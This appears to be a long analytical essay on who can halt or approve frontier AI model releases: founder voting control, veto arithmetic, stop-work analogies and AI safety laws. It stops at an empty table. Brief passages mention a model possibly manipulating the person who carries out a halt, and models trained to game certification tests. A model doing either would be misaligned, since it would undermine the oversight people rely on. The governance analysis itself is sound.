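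Only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director, so the board cannot dismiss him. Overseers of several investment funds complained in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can be fired only if he votes against himself. Boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive even when a founder has many votes, according to governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk*. OpenAI's directors used that authority in 2023 but failed to make the dismissal last.

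In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI. He described this as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). But nobody can overturn him at SpaceX, which now develops frontier models.

SpaceX is also exempt from the rule that most directors of a listed company must be independent. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists the company's finance chief, several venture capitalists, a private equity investor and a Google executive among its directors. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they would probably rely on management or outside advisers to judge the safety of a new Grok model. Shareholders may struggle to challenge a decision in court because the company's rules require arbitration for some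 legal claims, Wang reports.

### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes on general matters through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of those votes and no claim on profits. Seven founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, hold the share through a company they own together. They decide by majority how to use it, and Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore control the vote.

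Ten-vote shares would have given the founders similar control at first. Together they own roughly 10% of Anthropic, which would have carried about 53% of the votes. But after giving away the 80% of their stock that they have pledged to give away, they would own about 2% of the company and have only 17% of the votes. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much they give away, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that selling more stock to the public doesn't reduce it either.

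The founders use this share to elect three directors and to decide most proposals put to shareholders. The trust elects the other four directors through its single Class T share.

Outside shareholders decide the outcome if the founders can't reach a majority, for example if they split three to three with one abstention. The Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If 60% of the ordinary votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and it passes.

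Amodei is much less secure in his job than Zuckerberg or Musk. He and his sister need the support of two more founders to control the Class F share, and even all seven founders together can't elect most of the board. Directors chosen by the trust could dismiss him if they agreed to.

The trust has a board majority only when all four of its seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, described the board shortly before the listing, when one of those seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed about a model. Anthropic adopted new rules when it listed, which may have changed the tie-break, but an empty seat would still leave the trust without a majority.

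Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Altman returned to OpenAI with the support of its staff, so a rule that lets founders and staff act together could weaken the trust in the kind of dispute where it is most needed.

The founders' control can also end, because the Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow outside shareholders' efforts to replace the directors they elect.

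The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's.

| Company | Who elects most directors | Chief executive's voting power | Whether the board can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.6% | Yes, but he can replace the directors |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | Very small | Yes, if Page and Brin accept it |
| SpaceX | Musk | 85.1% before the listing | No, only Class B holders can |
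| Anthropic | The trust | One of seven founders who control 50.1% | Yes, with enough of the trust's directors |
| OpenAI | The foundation | Almost none | Yes, though the dismissal in 2023 lasted four days |

### Whether founder control protects costly safety decisions

Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. This could help safety. At an ordinary company, investors angry that the chief executive had delayed a profitable model for a year could elect directors who wanted to release it, but at Anthropic they would lose the vote. Amodei announced his training delay 11 days after the company listed, and no shareholder could have forced him to reverse it.

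*Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (2016), by Jordan, Kim and Liu, found that companies with two classes of shares, one carrying extra votes, faced less short-term market pressure than others. Shareholders don't necessarily lose by this. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of share since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes, so the extra votes may not have caused the better returns.

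Other studies found that founders and managers use their protection to benefit themselves. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared dual-class companies by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more and were more likely to make acquisitions that lost shareholders money. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. The gap between votes and ownership also tended to grow as the companies aged. Meta's Class C shares and the Anthropic founders' pledges could further widen the gap at those companies.

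These studies measured gains and losses to shareholders, which is a poor test of safety, because a founder who withheld a dangerous model might protect the public and still reduce the share price. The findings do show that founders with secure control often follow their own preferences at other people's expense. Founders with smaller stakes bear less of the loss. If a decision costs shareholders $10 billion, a founder with 13.4% of the shares loses $1.34 billion, and one with 6.7% loses half as much. A smaller stake therefore makes such a decision easier, whether it is to delay a model for safety or to rush one out for prestige.

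The defence also depends on shareholders wanting speed and founders wanting caution, but founder control can block pressure for more care as well as pressure for less. At Meta, a majority of outside votes may have supported the proposal on AI chatbots that Zuckerberg defeated with his voting control. This doesn't show that investors would accept a long delay, because they give up very little by voting for a proposal. Founders with secure control can choose either caution or speed. Zuckerberg delayed Meta's Muse agent for months, while Musk launched Grok 4 without publishing its safety documentation.

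A company can protect its board from investors without protecting the chief executive from the board. OpenAI does this through its foundation, and Anthropic partly does it through the trust. Shareholders at either company can't replace most of the directors for delaying a model, and those directors can still dismiss a chief executive who releases one recklessly. Zuckerberg's and Musk's votes protect them from both shareholders and directors, which is more protection than they need to delay a model for safety reasons.

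## Making it easier to halt than to proceed

A chief executive who wants to delay a dangerous model needs the power to stop it, but doesn't need the power to release one alone. A company could let the chief executive, the head of safety and a board committee each stop a model alone, but require all three to approve going ahead. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that rocket launches follow a similar rule. Controllers ask each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, though the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had no such power.

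*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the idea to a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run. The project would need a supermajority of its board to go past certain checkpoints, such as the start of pretraining or of internal use.

### The arithmetic of several vetoes

Suppose one reviewer catches an unsafe model 70% of the time and wrongly stops a safe one 10% of the time. The company then adds two equally accurate reviewers who judge independently, and lets any of the three halt a release. An unsafe model gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. A safe model goes ahead only if all three approve it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time, so the three reviewers wrongly stop 27.1% of safe models.

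| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can halt | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 65.7% | 0.1% |

A majority vote does better than a single reviewer on both measures, so it is the better alternative to compare with the veto. If 10 models in 1,000 are unsafe, vetoes stop about two more of them than a majority vote would, but also stop about 240 more safe ones. Vetoes are worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does, on average, at least 127 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. That is plausible when the danger is a catastrophe and a halt lasts a few weeks, but implausible for a routine product update.

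### Reviewers who share evidence or a boss

These figures depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If all three read the same test report and always reach the same verdict, they are no better than one reviewer. If they do so half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, they release about 16% of unsafe models, six times as many as fully independent reviewers. A company would gain more from a reviewer with different evidence, such as an outside tester, than from another executive reading the same summary.

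A shared boss causes a different problem. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, but each fears the chief executive and withholds half of their objections. Each then stops only 35% of unsafe models, and together they let 27.5% (0.65³) through. That is only slightly better than the 30% that one reviewer who spoke freely would let through.

The chief executive's power to override a halt can matter even more. If the chief executive overrides half of all halts regardless of their merits, the company releases the 2.7% of unsafe models that the reviewers miss and half of the rest, or 51% in total. It would release fewer unsafe models with one reviewer whose refusal was final.

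A perceptive chief executive who overrode 80% of mistaken halts but only 20% of correct ones would release 22% of unsafe models and stop 5% of safe ones, better than a single reviewer on both measures. This is a good reason to let someone lift mistaken halts, but it does little to justify choosing the person with the most to gain from a launch.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a theoretical reason to require agreement before an irreversible act. In one example, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. They all want what is best for humanity, and most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The most optimistic scientist effectively decides for the group, and is also the one most likely to have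 underestimated the danger.

In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has about a 16% chance of acting by mistake. If four people can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%.

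The same problem arises when any one person can block an action. If a good action has a true value of +1 and any of four people can veto it, at least one will do so about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. In their model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

The case for vetoes therefore depends on the fact that a company can reverse a mistaken halt but not every mistaken release, since the curse alone doesn't favour them. Requiring everyone's agreement makes sense for publishing weights, but a majority vote may be enough for a limited release that the company can withdraw.

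Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to their paper, defends unilateral action more generally. But a company can require agreement before a model is released and still let individuals warn people about it on their own.

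Vetoes inside one company don't remove the unilateralist's curse between companies. Suppose five companies develop the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 30% chance of mistakenly releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If one company gives three people a veto, and each independently has a 30% chance of wrongly approving the release, the overall chance falls only to 77%. If all five companies do this, it falls to 13%.

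### Whether workers use their power to stop

Many dangerous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. The US federal rule for offshore oil and gas, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, requires companies to let all personnel stop imminently dangerous work "without fear of reprisal".

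People often don't use stop-work authority when it matters most. On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, were removing insulation from a leaking pipe while the unit was still running. The pipe ruptured and caused a fire. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), some people there had recommended shutting the unit down, but nobody formally invoked stop-work authority. One employee told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

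Workers at the same refinery had stopped jobs over bad weather or missing protective equipment. Shutting down a whole production unit, a closer parallel to stopping a major AI release, was harder. The Board also cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. Some feared an angry reaction, and others doubted they could stop the work.

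More recent evidence comes from *Beneath the surface* (2026), Australian Unions' survey of 501 offshore oil and gas workers in early 2025. Seventy-two percent worried that raising a safety issue could hurt their job security, compared with 42% in an earlier survey of Australian workers in general. A quarter said management pressured workers not to raise concerns. Unions ran the survey and workers chose whether to answer, so it may overstate the problem.

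*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a workplace where stopping was easy. During a three-month study of an Australian water utility, a researcher rode along with six repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half the jobs he watched. They didn't have to justify the decision, and a better-equipped crew could usually finish the work. Formal safety checklists mattered much less, and the researcher saw one lead to a stoppage only once.

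This evidence comes from one organisation, where crews mostly stopped because somebody else could do the job better, not because they feared an accident. Still, it suggests that AI staff would halt a model more readily if their company expected some halts and had a next step ready, such as a limited release or a second round of testing.

The Chemical Safety Board recommends relying less on individual courage. A company can decide in advance which conditions require a shutdown, so that staff only have to check whether those conditions exist. Some AI frameworks have rules like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one under which, if the developer cannot achieve the necessary security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

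### Which existing powers work in only one direction

A halt power is one-way because its holder can stop a model but can't approve one alone. A chief executive with final authority has a two-way power and can do either. The table classifies the main arrangements at three developers, based on their published rules.

| Who holds the power | Can stop a model alone | Can approve a model alone | Type |
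|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Yes | Yes | Two-way |
| OpenAI's board | Yes | Yes, by reversing a halt | Two-way |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No | One-way |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | No | Advice only |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Yes | No | One-way |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently | No | One-way |
| Anthropic's board and trust, if the marginal risk argument plays a major role | Yes, either can refuse | No | One-way |
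| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Yes | Yes | Two-way |

Anthropic comes closest to the proposal, because its chief executive can't approve a model alone. OpenAI also comes close if its committee's unpublished contract requires the committee's approval for every launch.

Anthropic's policy contains another one-way power. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust can each declare, without the others' agreement, that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much. If the report covers models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, that declaration forces an external review.

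These arrangements are mostly voluntary. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a comparison of halting provisions in laws and company frameworks, lists no binding provisions for either Google DeepMind's framework or the Seoul commitments.

### Rules for lifting a halt

A veto has little effect if the person it inconveniences can cancel it. According to OSHAcademy, anybody on an American offshore facility can stop dangerous work, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" can restart it, and that person should record the decision in writing. Letting one person decide is quick, but that person may also be responsible for keeping the work on schedule.

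Canada's offshore industry in Newfoundland and Labrador sends disputes over refused work outside the company. If a worker refuses a task and the supervisor can't resolve the concern, it goes to a joint safety committee and then to the regulator's safety officer. Both the employer and the worker must accept the officer's decision, according to *Work Refusals*, guidance from the regulator, C-NLOER.

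*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes making a halt harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Staff might have to justify the halt in a report within an hour, and senior people would have to approve any extension. If the senior people considered the threat credible, the board would take over within several more hours and decide whether to resume. The person who carries out halts would have no contact with the model, in case it could manipulate them.

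Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a right to a fast appeal. The company would publish every override, naming the person responsible and giving the reason. The supervisor would also record decisions not to intervene, since a regulator can hold a power for years without using it. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.

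A company also needs a rule about resubmitting a halted model. Suppose a panel of three independent reviewers stops an unsafe model and management resubmits it unchanged to a new panel. Each panel has only a 2.7% chance of approving it, but the chance that at least one of ten panels will is 24%. Management should therefore have to show what has changed in the model, its safeguards or the evidence since the halt.

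### The costs of giving several people a veto

A reviewer could use a veto to bargain, for example by refusing to approve a launch until their team got a larger budget. An employee could also halt training to sabotage the company. Requiring a written safety reason, which others could check quickly, would make both harder. But some bargaining would still be possible, because a reviewer can usually find a real uncertainty to cite.

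Too many vetoes could also paralyse a company. With ten independent reviewers like those in the example, at least one would wrongly stop a safe model 65% of the time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses this problem for countries that might jointly control AI chips. It suggests that giving every major party a veto could be desirable, since AI development affects everyone, but says major states would probably reject being blocked from frontier research indefinitely. One alternative is to require only a set number of approvers to agree. Another is to fall back on a restrictive set of rules when they can't agree. An AI company could similarly keep offering its existing models, or release the new one to a few trusted users, while the dispute continued.

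Rivals would catch up somewhat, though perhaps less than chief executives fear. If each false halt lasts four weeks, moving from one reviewer to three with vetoes adds an average of about five days per safe model (17.1% of 28 days), or roughly 5% of a three-month lead. In the worst case, a long halt would come just as a rival launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and release should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have agreed to them, so that the first to sign doesn't have to slow down alone.

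Delay can also harm the public. A new model might help doctors treat a disease. It might also replace an older model that misbehaves more often, which was part of OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers who consider only the new model's dangers could leave people with something worse, so they should compare releasing it with what would happen during a halt, including what the company could do to restrict the older model. This comparison still requires judgment, and a veto gives the most weight to the most pessimistic reviewer.

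### Sharma's test for a board

In October 2026, Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, proposed a three-part test of whether a company's safety promises would survive commercial pressure.

- **Authority to pause.** The company specifies who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it. The person who overrides a pause must be named, with their reasons on record, before the release. A chief executive could not "proceed first and explain later".
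- **Money to sustain the delay.** The board checks, before approving a launch, that the company could afford to wait 90 days. Sharma chose that figure as a stress test and does not propose it as a standard length for a pause.
- **Consequences for bypassing the rules.** Any breach goes promptly to the responsible board committee, which requires a plan to correct it. Executives who override a safeguard without permission face clear penalties.

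Anthropic partly meets the first requirement, because it names two approvers but has no published rule for settling a disagreement between them. It could probably withstand a 90-day delay. On the third requirement, it promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for confirmed breaches, but doesn't say what would happen to a chief executive who released a model without the officer's approval.

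OpenAI clearly names its decision-maker, but that person can reject the advisory group's recommendation without publishing a reason. OpenAI's committee has formally requested delays twice, which is better evidence of a working power to halt than anything Anthropic has disclosed about its officer.

A company could pass Sharma's test on paper and still give way in a real dispute. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its procedures. They also warn against judging reviewers by how many models they stop, since frequent halts can mean either vigilant reviewers or careless work beforehand. They find it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. A board could collect that figure for every launch and rehearse a halt on a minor release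 to find out whether staff stop when the safety officer tells them to.

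## What the law requires of chief executives and boards

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States specifies who must approve a dangerous model. The European Union comes closest by asking developers, in its code of practice, to divide responsibility for risk between the board and the executives. California and New York mostly regulate what developers publish about their safety procedures, and let the companies design those procedures. Delaware's company law has no rules specific to AI, but it allows courts to hold directors personally liable for ignoring a serious danger.

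### The European Union's division of responsibility

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A developer can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that it complies. The code is voluntary, and a developer may use other methods instead (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

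That chapter asks developers to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code presumes that a large developer has done this if it makes four assignments:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership**, meaning the daily management of the risks, goes to senior executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research.
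- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance**, meaning checks on whether the whole system works, goes to somebody such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the body in charge of oversight.

OpenAI reportedly put one executive in charge of both research and safety in July 2026. Under the rule on monitoring, it would have to give the monitoring role to someone else to benefit from the presumption, and it may have done so.

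A chief executive can keep final authority under the code. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, but they choose who decides this. The board's committee oversees the process and doesn't have to approve each model. However, the developer must explain to the EU's AI Office how it reached each decision to proceed, an explanation the public rarely gets.

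Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, examining models and ordering recalls. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's revenue in each of four quarters matched Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission cannot fine the company's chief executive under these rules. By early December it had held these powers for only four months, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

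### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't require any particular practice. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment.

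The duty to comply gives a company's own rules legal force. If the framework that a developer publishes under SB 53 requires two people to approve a model, a chief executive who approves a release alone puts the company in breach of state law. But the company chooses those rules. OpenAI's framework for regulators refers to the appendix that gives the chief executive or a delegate the final decision, so a launch can comply even if the chief executive approves it over the advisory group's objections. A company can also change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

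SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the ban covers large developers' statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks, and whether they follow their own frameworks. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from the company. Anthropic recently took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, and being accused of lying about safety could cost a company more than the fine.

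The law's most useful provision for directors requires large developers to give staff who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations, and to share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. Directors can therefore learn about a danger that the chief executive would rather not mention. A quarterly report may still come too late to affect a launch. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first cyber warning.

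New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, and the two now share a ban on false statements and general wording on internal governance. An earlier version would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. New York also has stricter penalties for repeat violations, of up to $3 million. Like California, it penalises the company and doesn't require the board to approve a model.

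### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They followed it in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is narrower and would do more to check a developer's decisions.

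Under the bill, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the government. At least every six months, the organisation would assess whether the benefits of the developer's models outweighed their catastrophic risk. This would be a much stronger test than California's, which is mainly whether a company follows its own rules. The organisation would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so a chief executive couldn't hold back a bad one. But the bill doesn't require the company to give the report to its directors.

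The bill assigns no duties specifically to chief executives or boards. A separate annual audit would examine the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out its safety framework, so a developer whose safety officer has no power might get a poor result. The lead auditor would have to sign the audit, but no executive would have to certify that a model is safe.

An executive could still go to prison, but only for wilfully breaking a suspension order from the secretary of commerce or directing others to break it. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days with the possibility of renewal. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $10 million a day, and anyone responsible for a wilful violation could get up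 to ten years in prison. The prison penalty wouldn't apply to a chief executive who approved a reckless launch before any order existed.

The bill's general rule on false statements is narrower than California's. It prohibits developers from knowingly giving inaccurate or misleading information in the report they publish when they release a model. The largest developers could also be fined for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report they send the government after each assessment, even without proof that they knew about it. Large developers could be fined for false information in their registration too.

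The *FRONTIER Act* would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers regarding incident reporting, outside audits or disclosure of catastrophic risks. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) identifies the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets, though the word "new" might leave room to defend existing laws. Unlike the June draft, the July bill puts no time limit on this ban.

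The bill would give little help to staff who object to a chief executive's decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could report a safety incident through the bill's confidential channel for the public, but the bill doesn't protect that employee from dismissal. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they don't clearly belong to any of the three areas.

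The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reports. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

Senators have discussed a broader rule, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would put the burden of proof on the company, as NASA's normal launch reviews did. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By late September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan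 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a separate framework that gives the federal government a role in testing models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

### Delaware's duty to monitor critical risks

Directors of Delaware companies already have a duty to watch for serious dangers. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid large penalties over illegal payments to doctors. The court said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. Later cases established that directors break this duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

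Shareholders have to show bad faith to establish liability, and carelessness isn't enough. They also have to give specific facts before they can question witnesses. The judge in the *Caremark* case called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and courts have dismissed most of them since.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had been contaminated with listeria, killing three people. The court relied on the complaint's allegations that the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and that managers had received worrying test results that never reached the directors. The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream, so the directors couldn't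 leave it entirely to management.

Shareholders used the same argument against Boeing's directors after the two 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the claim go ahead, finding that the complaint described a board that had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't discuss it regularly, and heard about it from management only when management chose to raise it. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid the money to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and create an independent channel for employees' concerns.

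An AI developer's board would be in a stronger legal position than Boeing's if it had a working safety committee. After hackers broke into software made by SolarWinds, shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack was discovered. A judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the company had assigned cybersecurity to committees and the complaint didn't show bad faith. The judge also doubted that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk when the company had broken no law.

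A developer that ignores its own safety framework now violates SB 53, and directors who knowingly let it do so are easier to sue in Delaware. The law could therefore have more effect there than its small fines alone would. Anthropic's directors also receive specialists' objections with each Risk Report, so they would find it hard to claim ignorance. But shareholders need documents to prove what a board knew. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,000 before suing. Since a 2025 change to Delaware law, shareholders can mostly request only formal board records.

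The duty applies to chief executives too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must watch for dangers and report them within their own areas of responsibility, and a chief executive's area is the whole company. Neither this duty nor the directors' version requires anyone to choose the safer option, so a chief executive who told the board everything and then released a risky model would be hard to sue successfully.

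Directors of a public benefit corporation still have a duty to monitor the company. They also face a second kind of lawsuit, in which shareholders claim that they failed to balance profit against the company's public purpose. To bring this suit at a listed company such as Anthropic, shareholders must own either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That is far easier to meet than the 10% they need to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement.

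Shareholders who sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balanced profit against other interests would struggle to win. Delaware protects the decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Owning shares in the company isn't by itself such a conflict, so Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic probably wouldn't remove this protection. Members of the public can't sue for a failure to balance, even if a model has harmed them. OpenAI's terms with California and Delaware go further by requiring directors to put its mission first on safety questions.

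### Executives who certify accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders had denied knowing about the fraud. The Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison.

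Prosecutors have found it hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this rule. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a later civil case, a court ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

Evidence that certification improved company accounts is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the leaders of almost 950 large companies to certify recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that investors hardly reacted to whether a company did so on time, which suggests that they learned little from the signatures. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to alter their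 operations, for example by cutting research to reach a profit target. The act also changed auditing and penalties, so certification may not have caused either effect.

The second result suggests a risk for AI. If a chief executive had to certify that a model had passed certain tests, staff might choose easier tests or train the model to do well on them, and the certificate could be true without the model being any safer.

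Dario Amodei already has to certify Anthropic's financial reports because the company is listed. Those reports discuss safety risks, so a knowingly false statement about a model could make him personally liable if it mattered to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission has penalised a chief executive over safety claims before. Dennis Muilenburg of Boeing paid $1 million to settle with the commission, and Boeing paid $200 million. Sam Altman signs no such certificate because OpenAI is not listed.

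### Senior managers at British banks

The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individuals responsible for the financial crisis. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

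Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that a manager did not act reasonably. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail and carries a maximum sentence of seven years.

Regulators have used these powers sparingly. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job for more than three years. After a computer migration at TSB locked many customers out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620, but did not fine its chief executive. Assigning responsibility precisely can therefore put the blame on a specialist below the chief executive, and at an AI company that could be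 the safety officer.

In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms had a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer, and the survey didn't measure whether banks took fewer dangerous risks. It is better evidence that managers knew their responsibilities than that banks became safer.

The table compares the laws.

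| Law | Who must be responsible | What the board must do | Who enforces it | Penalties for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
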